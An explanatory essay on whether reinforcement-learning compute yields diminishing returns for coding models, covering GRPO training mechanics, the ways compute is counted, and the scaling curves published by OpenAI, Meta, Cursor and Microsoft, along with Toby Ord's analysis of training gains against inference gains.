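# Returns to scaling reinforcement learning compute on coding tasks

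## What does a return to reinforcement learning compute mean for a coding model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A system makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kind of attempt more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use RL late in a model's development. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a model usually first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and RL typically follows. Programming suits RL because the training system can check the model's program automatically by running it against a set of tests. The result becomes the training score, or execution reward.

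All of this takes computation, which developers have been buying in fast-growing amounts. The return to RL compute is how much a given addition of computation improves the model's pass rate (the share of its attempts that succeed). Its size depends on how we count the computation and what we mean by "addition", so two people who disagree about whether returns are shrinking may be measuring different things.

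### One training step

Training starts from the base model, which is the model before RL, and proceeds in steps. In each step, the model gets a batch of problems and makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at each. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this in unusual detail. Each step for its model R1-Zero used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts in all. DeepSeek's coding training data held 17,000 competition problems and 8,000 bugs from real GitHub issues. The quality of the tests matters because the model learns whatever they reward. Some competition problems had no public tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write test generators, then threw out tests that known-correct solutions failed and kept tests that caught known-wrong ones.

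Suppose now that the model makes eight attempts at one problem and two of them pass. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the group's mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus that mean:

- each of the two passing attempts gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- each of the six failing attempts gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The positive advantages add up to 1.5 and the negative ones to −1.5. The update therefore makes programs like the two that passed more likely and programs like the six that failed less likely. It applies each attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt, so a clumsy but harmless line in a passing program is reinforced as much as the line that solved the problem.

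DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* for dropping the division, because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. The choice may not matter much for the final score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried both versions in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and saw similar performance.

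If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. If all eight pass, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. In both cases the computer has generated and tested eight programs and the comparison among them gives the update nothing to work with. (Some recipes add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, and that term can still move the weights, as *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) points out.)

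Groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call them silent and give their probability as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of attempts and p is each attempt's chance of success. With eight attempts, the probability is about 10% if p is 25%, and 66% if p is 5% or 95%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. The figure for a set of coding problems could be quite different, because it depends on how hard the problems are for the model.

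Silent groups are one reason returns might shrink. As the model improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt, and those problems stop contributing to training. In *DAPO* (2025), an open RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tested on mathematics, the share of fully solved problems rose throughout training. Liu and colleagues note that a model also gets no reward signal from problems it never answers correctly. To work around this, DAPO discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Khatri and colleagues leave silent groups out of the update without replacing them, and permanently drop a problem once the model's pass rate on it reaches 90%.

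### Counting the compute

RL compute covers sampling the attempts, scoring them and updating the model. Sampling usually takes the most compute. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) generated attempts and only 16 updated the model. Running the tests is harder to count. DeepSeek's code executor needs no GPU memory but is slow, so DeepSeek runs it alongside the sampling to reduce the delay. A total in GPU-hours will mostly leave out the testing, except where GPUs sit idle waiting for results.

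Researchers report the total in one of three units:

- **GPU-hours**, one chip occupied for one hour. This is close to what a developer pays for, but it depends on the chip and includes idle time.
- **Operations**, the number of arithmetic calculations. This leaves out idle time and allows comparison across chips, though outsiders often have to estimate it.
- **Steps**, the number of updates to the model. Steps are the easiest to log and the least reliable as a measure of cost.

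Steps are an unreliable measure of compute because the compute per step changes, often within a single run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200 of 10,400. The whole run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. The average was just under 10 GPU-hours per step, but a late step must have used considerably more than an early one. If answers grow from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens over a run, sampling takes at least four times as much compute per step at the end as at the start. A score that rises steadily when plotted against steps will then show slowing gains when plotted against GPU-hours.

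Some of the extra length may not reflect learning. Liu and colleagues traced part of it to a flaw in GRPO's formula, which spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token in a short one.

Batch size also changes how much compute each step takes. In the smaller runs by Khatri and colleagues, 1,000 steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours. Their largest run, with a bigger batch, took 100,000 GPU-hours for 7,400 steps, or about nine times as many GPU-hours per step.

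A training "step" can mean either a round of sampling or a single update, and DAPO makes 16 updates per round. DAPO beat an earlier DeepSeek result on a mathematics exam, 50 points to 47, with half the training steps. But a DAPO step can involve many attempts that the system throws away, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) counts this extra sampling and evaluation as substantial overhead. The DAPO team argues that the longest answers dominate generation time anyway, and that in its own test the version with resampling reached the same score faster. That may well be right, but using half the steps doesn't necessarily mean using half the compute.

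GPU-hours work best for comparing points on one curve, where the model and the hardware stay the same. The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the largest run by Khatri and colleagues both happened to use about 100,000 GPU-hours, but the first was for a model of some 660 billion parameters on Nvidia H800 chips, and the second was for a model of 8 billion on the newer GB200.

### The log-linear curve

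Developers often plot a model's score against compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal distance represents a multiplication by the same factor. If the points fall on a straight line, the relation is *log-linear*:

R = a + b log C

R is the pass rate, C is the compute, a sets the height of the line and b sets its slope. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, b. The table shows an invented case in which the model scores 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours and gains 5 points with every doubling.

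| Total GPU-hours | Pass rate | GPU-hours spent on the last 5 points | Points per 1,000 of those GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | | |
| 2,000 | 45% | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000 | 50% | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | 55% | 4,000 | 1.25 |
| 16,000 | 60% | 8,000 | 0.63 |
| 32,000 | 65% | 16,000 | 0.31 |

The last 5 points took sixteen times as much compute as the first 5. On a log-linear curve, one more GPU-hour adds about b/(C ln 2) points, where b is the gain per doubling of compute and C is the total GPU-hours used so far. That gain halves whenever total compute doubles. A log-linear curve therefore shows diminishing returns in the ordinary economic sense from the start, and each further point takes more compute than the last.

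A log-linear rise in pass rate cannot continue forever, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. In the invented example, it would reach that limit after twelve doublings of compute, at about 4.1 million GPU-hours. The interesting question is whether the curve flattens well before then.

### Three meanings of diminishing returns

"Are returns diminishing?" can mean at least three things.

Diminishing returns can mean that gains per GPU-hour shrink. They always shrink on a log-linear curve, where each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, so shrinking gains alone cannot show that the trend has changed.

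Diminishing returns can mean that the gain from each doubling of compute shrinks, for example from 5 points to 4 and then to 3. Scores plotted against the logarithm of compute would then fall below a straight line, which would matter to a developer whose plans assume a constant gain per doubling.

Or it can mean that the score has a ceiling, which it will not pass however much compute is added. If there is a ceiling, gains per doubling must eventually shrink towards zero, but they can also shrink towards zero without one. A model might start at 40% and gain 5 points from the first doubling of compute. If each later doubling brings half the gain of the one before, the scores run 45, 47.5, 48.75 and so on, and never reach 50. If the gains are instead 5, 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and so on, the scores run 45, 47.5, 49.2, 50.4 and eventually reach 100. The two models would be level after two doublings and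 less than half a point apart after three, even though only the first is close to its limit.

From here on, "bending" is used in the second and third senses, meaning either shrinking gains per doubling or a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues built a ceiling into the S-shaped curve they fitted to their runs.

### One run, or many models

A curve of score against compute can come from two different sources. For a within-run curve, researchers train one model and test it at intervals. Very little changes along such a curve except the amount of training, so it is reasonable to credit the rise in score to the compute. Khatri and colleagues, for example, kept the model and the training data fixed and held out 1,000 problems for validation, drawn from the same source as the training problems. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of these problems 16 times. Their main runs were in mathematics, with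 a smaller test on mathematics and code together.

A curve from a single training run can mix the effect of more training with the effect of a changed recipe (the set of choices that define a run). When DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in R1-Zero's training, both the score and the length of the answers jumped, so a smooth line drawn through that run would combine the two effects.

The alternative is to plot the scores of successive released models against the RL compute used to train each one. Khatri and colleagues, for instance, cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. Such comparisons cover far more compute than most published runs, and they concern the models people use. But a new release may also have a different base model, new training data and new tools, any of which can raise the score.

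A line drawn through different models' training compute and scores can wrongly suggest that more RL makes a model worse. DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours to train and scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while R1 took 41,000 and scored 79.8%. The line through these two points slopes downwards because R1 began RL from a better starting point. It had already been fine-tuned on worked examples, many of which DeepSeek had produced with R1-Zero, so part of R1-Zero's compute contributed to R1 without being counted in R1's total.

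The opposite error is just as easy to make. If each new release starts from a stronger base model, scores across releases may keep rising in a straight line even while the gains from additional RL compute are shrinking within each model's training.

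## What have developers' own curves shown, from o1 onwards?

The chart that started the discussion of RL compute appeared in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), the post that introduced o1. It has two scatter plots of pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, against compute on a logarithmic scale. In one plot the compute is what OpenAI used to train o1, and in the other it is what o1 used to think before answering. Pass@1 rises with compute in both.

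Both plots measure accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, not coding. OpenAI did not give the amount of compute, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, which tries to estimate the size of these training runs from public hints, found no figure for o1. The plots therefore show that accuracy rose as compute multiplied, but not how many GPU-hours each point of accuracy required.

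OpenAI wrote that o1's performance "consistently improves" with more RL, without limiting the claim to mathematics, although its chart showed only mathematics scores. Others extended the claim to code. Epoch AI, for example, looked at two OpenAI charts of AIME scores and one chart from DeepSeek-R1, and suggested that performance grows with RL much as it does with pre-training, "at least for math and coding tasks".

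That may well be true, but it is a guess about code from evidence about mathematics, and there is some reason to be careful with it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their own training runs and then trained for 150 steps more. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well and the later coding scores less reliably. (Their training problems were mostly or entirely mathematical, so a run devoted to code might behave better.)

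### Codeforces and the informatics olympiad

Five months later, OpenAI published much more about code in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The paper rates OpenAI's models on Codeforces, a website that runs timed programming contests and rates competitors.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
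| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, which is o1 with extra RL on coding | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full selection method | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2,724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI simulated the ratings because the models did not enter live contests. It used twelve top-division contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the models' training data, and ran each program against the full set of tests. A model could submit up to ten programs per problem. Codeforces awards more points for faster solutions, which would favour a model that can work on every problem at once. To reduce that advantage, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI used these points to rank o3 in each contest,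 then found the rating that best fit those ranks.

Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings in chess. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that competitor A finishes ahead of competitor B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. The 415 points between o1-preview and o1 correspond to a 92% chance that o1 finishes ahead, and the 134 points between o1 and o1-ioi to a 68% chance. A rating has no fixed top, unlike a pass rate, so it cannot level off merely because a model has solved everything.

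The paper's only plot with RL compute on an axis again measures performance on competitive mathematics. Its Codeforces figures compare the systems' ratings without plotting them against RL compute. The rating rose by 450 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, by another 415 to o1 and by another 134 to o1-ioi. OpenAI does not say how much extra compute the last step took. If it took very little, these gains are compatible with returns that hold steady or even grow, but if it took a lot, returns were shrinking fast.

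The step from o1 to o1-ioi is still the most informative one in the table, because OpenAI describes what it did. It resumed RL from the finished o1 model, concentrated on difficult programming problems, and steered the model towards C++ and the answer format of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the contest it was preparing for. The additional RL raised the coding score by 134 points, but we don't know how much of that gain came from the amount of training and how much from its new focus on contest programming.

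The rating for o3 is harder to interpret because it depends a good deal on selection among many attempts. OpenAI drew 1,162 attempts at each problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function, and submitted the top ones, up to the limit of ten. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 attempts were correct. Ten attempts picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, yet o3's first submission passed. Among the problems that o3 solved, there were seven on which ten random picks would have succeeded at most 11% of the time. OpenAI presents o3 as a test of what RL can do without coding strategies designed by people, and nobody wrote the selection rules by hand. But the rating of 2,724 still reflects 1,162 attempts per problem and a ranking step, so it doesn't show how o3 would rate if it wrote only one program per problem, or ten.

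The olympiad results show how much selection and submission limits can affect scores. At IOI 2024, like the human contestants, o1-ioi had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 programs per problem. OpenAI split the problems into their scored subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on model-written test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted programs from the highest-ranked ones. o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. If OpenAI had chosen the 50 submissions at random, the average score would have been 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no selection method, the score was 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

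All three scores come from the same trained model, so the rise from 156 to 362 involved no additional RL. Olympiad scores are comparable across models only when the submission rules are the same.

OpenAI later tried o3 on the same six problems. With 50 submissions per problem, o3 scored 395.64, against 213 for o1-ioi. OpenAI generated about a thousand o3 samples per problem and simply submitted the 50 that had used the most thinking. It concluded that large-scale RL "alone" can reach this level. The result supports the narrower claim that o3 no longer needed the hand-built selection method. It doesn't show that the quantity of RL made the difference, because OpenAI does not say whether o3 had the same base model as o1. The o3 version in the olympiad test was also later than the Codeforces version and had more recent training data.

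The paper also reports two tests that are closer to ordinary software work, and the apparent return to training depends heavily on the test used. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style tasks, o1 succeeded on 63.92% of first attempts, only 3.03 points more than o1-preview. On Codeforces, the same two models were much further apart, with o1-preview at the 62nd percentile and o1 at the 89th. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, o3 scored 22.8 points above o1, and OpenAI notes that o3's training used significantly more compute.

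### The tenfold increase from o1 to o3

When it released o3 in April, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still saw clear gains. The improvement from o1 to o3 therefore doesn't measure the return to training compute alone, because inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer, also rose roughly tenfold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI's Nat McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to the larger scale of RL. Neither his explanation nor the release post separates the effect of training compute from that of inference compute.

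OpenAI illustrated the claim with a chart during its livestream. Epoch AI describes the chart as plotting AIME scores for o1 and o3 against training compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scored around 25%. Epoch AI infers that the axis measures only RL compute, because a model with so little total training would solve hardly any AIME problems. That seems right to me, though the presenters did not explain the axis.

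A score that keeps rising across four orders of magnitude is good evidence that the gains from RL on mathematics did not run out quickly. OpenAI offered no equivalent curve for code. In the release post, it claims new records on Codeforces and SWE-bench, but those are the scores of finished models. The post's charts of performance against cost cover AIME and GPQA, a set of science questions.

### Muse Spark

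Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), the post that launched the company's new family of models, has two plots of scores against RL compute, "measured in steps". Later research papers cite the plots as evidence for log-linear returns.

The left-hand plot shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data. Pass@16 is the share of tasks on which at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Meta reports both because pass@1 would rise while pass@16 stayed flat or fell if training only made a model repeat solutions it already found occasionally. Both rose log-linearly, and Meta concludes that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning.

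The right-hand plot shows accuracy on held-out tasks, which Meta did not use in training. Accuracy rises there too, and Meta calls the improvement smooth and predictable, but it uses the stronger term "log-linear" only for the training data. Scores on training tasks can rise partly because the model has seen those tasks before, so the held-out plot is better evidence of general ability.

Meta does not name the tasks in either plot or give a breakdown. The tasks may include programming, since Muse Spark is a general model, but the curves do not show how fast coding improves with RL. Elsewhere in the post, Meta lists coding workflows among the areas where Muse Spark still has gaps.

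Training steps are also a poor stand-in for compute here, because the compute used per step presumably rose, fell and rose again. Meta's training penalised long thinking, and in response, on some evaluations such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then compressed its reasoning to far fewer tokens, and then lengthened it again.

Later citations have not always reported these results accurately. Cheng and colleagues correctly say in one place that Muse Spark showed log-linear gains in training scores with RL steps. Elsewhere, they list it among the works that derive a log-linear law in compute, and write out the equation. Meta's post on Muse Spark contains no such equation and gives no compute total.

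### Coding scores during training

Two developers have come closer to what we want, which is a coding score that the developer tracked as RL compute grew.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it built Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but scaled RL "20x further". It reports that the new model's score on an internal benchmark of real-world coding problems quickly passed Composer 1's and kept climbing, with the largest gains on hard tasks. Cursor also says that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

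Cursor's result is better evidence about coding than anything OpenAI or Meta published. The base model stayed the same, so a better starting point cannot explain the gain, and the 20-fold increase in reinforcement learning covers more than four doublings. However, outsiders cannot check much of it. The benchmark is private, Cursor gives a ratio instead of an amount, and "continues to climb" could describe either a straight line or one that is gradually flattening.

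Cursor's later releases are less useful for this purpose. Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot's open-source model Kimi K2.5 by continuing its pre-training on code and then applying RL. The *Composer 2 technical report* says that RL improved both average and best-of-K performance, which is the same kind of check as Meta's pass@16, but on coding. Composer 2.5 started from the same open-source model, but Cursor's *Composer 2.5* credits the improvement to a combination of more training, more complex tasks and new learning methods, so the effect of the extra compute cannot be isolated.

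The other developer is Microsoft, whose June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, plots public coding benchmarks over the course of RL. Microsoft trained separate specialist models before merging them. For the specialist in science, mathematics and contest programming, it plots AIME 2025 and a hard subset of LiveCodeBench v6, a benchmark of programming problems. For the specialist in software engineering and tool use, it plots SWE-bench Verified. All scores are pass@1. Microsoft calls these long runs "climbs" and describes them as log-linear over many thousands of steps.

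As far as Microsoft could ensure, the model had not trained on the LiveCodeBench problems. The subset contains only problems from after January 2025, and Microsoft removed exact copies, near-copies and close paraphrases of benchmark questions from its training data. That data included 160,000 programming problems with tests and a collection of more than 5 million science and mathematics problems, so some of the improvement in the coding score may have come from practice at mathematics. Microsoft also found that adding science and mathematics tasks helped with software engineering.

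The curve for the science and programming specialist combines more than one RL run. Early on, small numerical differences between the software that generated attempts and the software that updated the model would build up until training collapsed. To recover, Microsoft collected about a million successful attempts from the RL run so far, fine-tuned a base model on them, and resumed RL from there. It used the same procedure to switch to newer base models as they became available.

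Microsoft's more detailed version of the plot marks each restart and gives each base model its own colour, which most developers don't do. Because the curve spans several base models, it mixes the effect of more training with the effect of better base models. A count of RL steps would also leave out the compute used for fine-tuning.

The steps also became more expensive. Microsoft began with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer and doubled it repeatedly until it reached 128,000. Most answers stay well below the limit, so the cost did not rise sixteenfold, but the hardest problems make use of the space. To see what this can do to a curve, suppose that a score gains 5 points whenever the number of steps doubles:

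- If every step costs the same, the score gains 5 points per doubling of compute.
- If the cost of a step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, doubling the steps quadruples the total compute. The score then gains 5 points per quadrupling, or 2.5 points per doubling.

The line is straight in both cases, but the return to compute is half as large in the second. If the compute per step jumps at a few points, as it may when a developer doubles the length limit, a line that is straight when plotted against steps will have kinks when plotted against compute.

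Discarded attempts also add to the compute used. Microsoft first samples 16 attempts at a problem and continues only if the pass rate is between 5% and 80%, or 1 to 12 successes. It then samples 112 more and drops the problem if the pass rate across all 128 is below 10% or above 80%. As with DAPO, this extra sampling will probably grow as the model improves, unless the developer keeps supplying harder problems.

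The released model's scores are not the endpoints of these curves. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, but that was on the full benchmark rather than the hard subset, and after Microsoft had merged the specialists through fine-tuning and given the merged model a short final round of RL.

### What outsiders can conclude about coding

The table puts the disclosures side by side.

| Disclosure | Score | Measure of training | Base model |
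|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 post | AIME mathematics | Compute on a log scale, no amount given | One model, o1 |
| OpenAI, programming paper | Codeforces, IOI, software tasks | None; compares models | Not stated |
| OpenAI, o3 livestream | AIME mathematics | Compute; o3 at ten times o1 | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Unnamed tasks, both training and held-out | Steps | One model, Muse Spark |
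| Cursor, Composer 1.5 | Private coding benchmark | A ratio, 20 times Composer 1 | Unchanged |
| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 | LiveCodeBench subset, SWE-bench Verified | Steps | Changed during the science and programming climb |

I think it is beyond serious doubt that more RL improves coding performance. It has done so at OpenAI, Cursor and Microsoft, on several different tests. Cursor's gains came as it increased RL twentyfold on the same base model.

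No row of the table gives both a coding score and an amount of compute, so nobody outside these companies can calculate how many points a doubling of RL compute adds in coding, or whether that number is falling. The claim that coding scores rise by a steady amount with each doubling of compute rests mostly on Microsoft's curves, which are plotted against steps rather than compute.

The absence of a plateau is also weak evidence that returns are holding up. Companies choose which runs and benchmarks to publish, usually to accompany a launch, and are unlikely to include a run that stalled. Also, when a model stops improving, its developer allows longer answers, finds harder problems or switches to a better base model, then continues training. A curve that joins these stages can hide the slowdown, as can a line drawn across successive releases.

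## How much of the gain came from training, and how much from longer answers?

A model usually writes longer answers after RL, so its score may have risen because training taught it to use each token better or because training taught it to use more tokens. The developer pays for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer. If most of the improvement depends on those tokens, a curve of score against RL compute overstates what training achieved by itself.

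*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of Nvidia reasoning models, identifies longer reasoning chains as the main cause of the improvement in one RL stage. That stage first limited answers to 24,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 32,000.

### Splitting one model's gain in two

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, tried to measure the gains from training and from longer answers separately in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He needed a reasoning model and the model it had started from, so he chose Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed it had started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

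Claude 3.7 Sonnet can think for a short or a long time, so it has several scores on each benchmark. Ord plotted these scores against answer length in tokens, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a straight line through them. He used the line to estimate what Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score with answers as long as the older model's. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain from training at a fixed length. The rest of the rise, along the line to the longest answers, is the gain from length.

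| Benchmark | Subject | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | Competition mathematics | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

None of the three is a coding benchmark. The longest answers were up to 30 times as long as the older model's on MATH level 5, and more than 10 times as long on GPQA Diamond.

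The scores came from Epoch AI, which had reached a different answer with them. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), reasoning training and longer thinking contribute about equally. Epoch AI measured the effect of training by switching off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, but even then the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord's method corrects for that. (The units differ as well: Epoch AI converted the gains into equivalent amounts of pre-training compute, while Ord counted percentage points.)

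Ord points out that the trend cannot stay linear near 0%, where the older model's Mock AIME score lies. He reports that with an S-shaped curve, the gain from longer answers is still much larger than the gain from training. He guessed which model Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from, but an error there would probably favour his conclusion, because a better starting model would mean that RL contributed even less at fixed length.

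A more serious difficulty is that the split depends on which change is counted first. Ord counts the gain from training first, then the gain from longer answers. Reversing the order would require knowing how the older model would have done with 30 times as many tokens, and his data contain only one point for that model. If the extra tokens wouldn't have helped it, training would be worth all 34 points on MATH level 5 to a user who can afford long answers, and 6 points to a user who can't. The 82% figure therefore doesn't mean that a developer could have had 82% of the gain without RL. Ord agrees that RL made the long answers useful, but he claims that most of the gain arrives only if someone also pays for them.

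### The two slopes

The decomposition covers only the step from a model without reasoning training to one with it. Later the same month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord asked what gains further RL would bring. His main evidence is two AIME plots that OpenAI published with o1, one against training compute and the other against inference compute. The plots share a vertical axis, and each horizontal axis covers about a hundredfold increase in compute, so he could compare the slopes directly.

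He read a rise from about 20% to 80% on the inference plot and from about 33% to 66% on the training plot. As a check, he read a third curve from the o3 launch video, where accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his readings.

| Curve | Increase in compute | Rise in score | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
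|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100× |
| o1, RL | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | about 4,300× |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | about 7,400× |

Ord rounds the RL slope to half the inference slope, or 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. A rise of 60 points then takes 60/15 = 4 tenfold increases, or 10,000× the compute. The rounding more than doubles the compute estimate from the o1 plot, but this makes little difference to the argument because readings of these charts are rough anyway.

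The same reasoning gives a general exchange rate. If inference compute grows by a factor I, the score rises by 30 log₁₀ I points. If RL compute grows by a factor T, it rises by 15 log₁₀ T. The two gains are equal when

15 log₁₀ T = 30 log₁₀ I, so T = I²

It takes 100 times the RL compute to match the gain from 10 times the inference compute, and 10,000 times the RL compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. Ten times the RL compute gives the same gain as √10, or about 3.2, times the inference compute.

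Ord tested that last figure on finished models. OpenAI says o3 had about ten times the training compute of o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to reach the same score. Similarly, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, the only coding benchmark in the argument.

The SWE-bench comparison cannot confirm the exchange rate because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute. He notes that the gap would fit a further tenfold increase, but he infers that increase from the pattern he is trying to test. He also warned in his essay on the decomposition that comparisons between released models overstate RL's contribution because they include gains from other sources.

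The slope for inference has broader support. Ord finds that scores rise similarly, from about 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an AIME benchmark and for several OpenAI models on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. He also notes that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

The training plot also gives no answer lengths. If o1's answers grew during its training, some of the 16.5 points per tenfold increase in training compute came from the extra tokens, and the return to training at a fixed length was even lower than Ord's slope.

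### From a hundredfold to a millionfold

Ord then compares RL with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. He cites two estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. By his exchange rate, matching that increase in inference takes 1,000² = 1,000,000 times as much RL compute. A further millionfold increase in RL compute would therefore improve performance about as much as one GPT generation of pre-training.

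The estimate of a million is much less certain than the 10,000, because it multiplies one rough conversion by another. It falls to about 285,000 with the unrounded o1 slopes. The conversion from pre-training to inference affects it more than the rounding does, and one of the two estimates behind that conversion comes from a paper on board games. If a hundredfold increase in pre-training were equivalent to only a hundredfold increase in inference, the million would become 10,000.

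Even so, Ord thinks the early expansion of RL was worthwhile, because RL began as a tiny share of total training compute. Suppose RL compute is 1% of pre-training compute. A tenfold increase in RL takes the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, a rise of only 9%. Once RL matches pre-training, another tenfold increase takes the total from 2 to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord took a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as a sign that xAI's RL compute had reached the level of its pre-training compute, and he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point.

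He has since softened his conclusion. The October post predicts perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from ten times as much RL. The November 2025 revision, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much. The post ends by suggesting that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and the revision changes this to "may be losing".

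### Fewer steps than the compute suggests

Ord initially explained a shallow RL slope by how little a model learns from each attempt. In an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), he estimated that an attempt at a frontier task could take a million tokens and end in a single pass or fail, which provides less than one bit of information per million tokens.

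In the comments on the October post, a reader objected that this cannot explain a slope. If RL needs k times as much compute as a more efficient method to learn the same thing, its curve is

R = a + b log(C/k) = (a − b log k) + b log C

where R is the score and C the compute. The line sits lower but is just as steep. To make it shallower, RL would have to become less efficient as training goes on. Ord accepted the point, and the two of them found a mechanism that might do it.

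Each training step takes more compute as answers get longer. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps, or roughly one token per step. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, n, total compute grows with n², so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If the score also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half its slope against the logarithm of steps. More generally, if length grows as nᵏ, the slope shrinks by a factor of k + 1.

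The effect is slightly milder with R1-Zero's numbers, because its answers did not start at zero length. Going from 800 to 8,000 steps multiplies the tokens generated by about 51 rather than 100, so the slope against tokens would be 58% of the slope against steps. But each token in a long answer takes more compute to generate than one in a short answer, which lowers the slope again.

Ord said he was not sure of the calculation because it rests on "a couple of biggish assumptions". The largest is that the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps. For coding, the best support for this comes from Microsoft's curves for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft describes the curves as log-linear in steps, and it repeatedly raised the length limit while producing them. However, these curves don't establish that o1 follows the same pattern.

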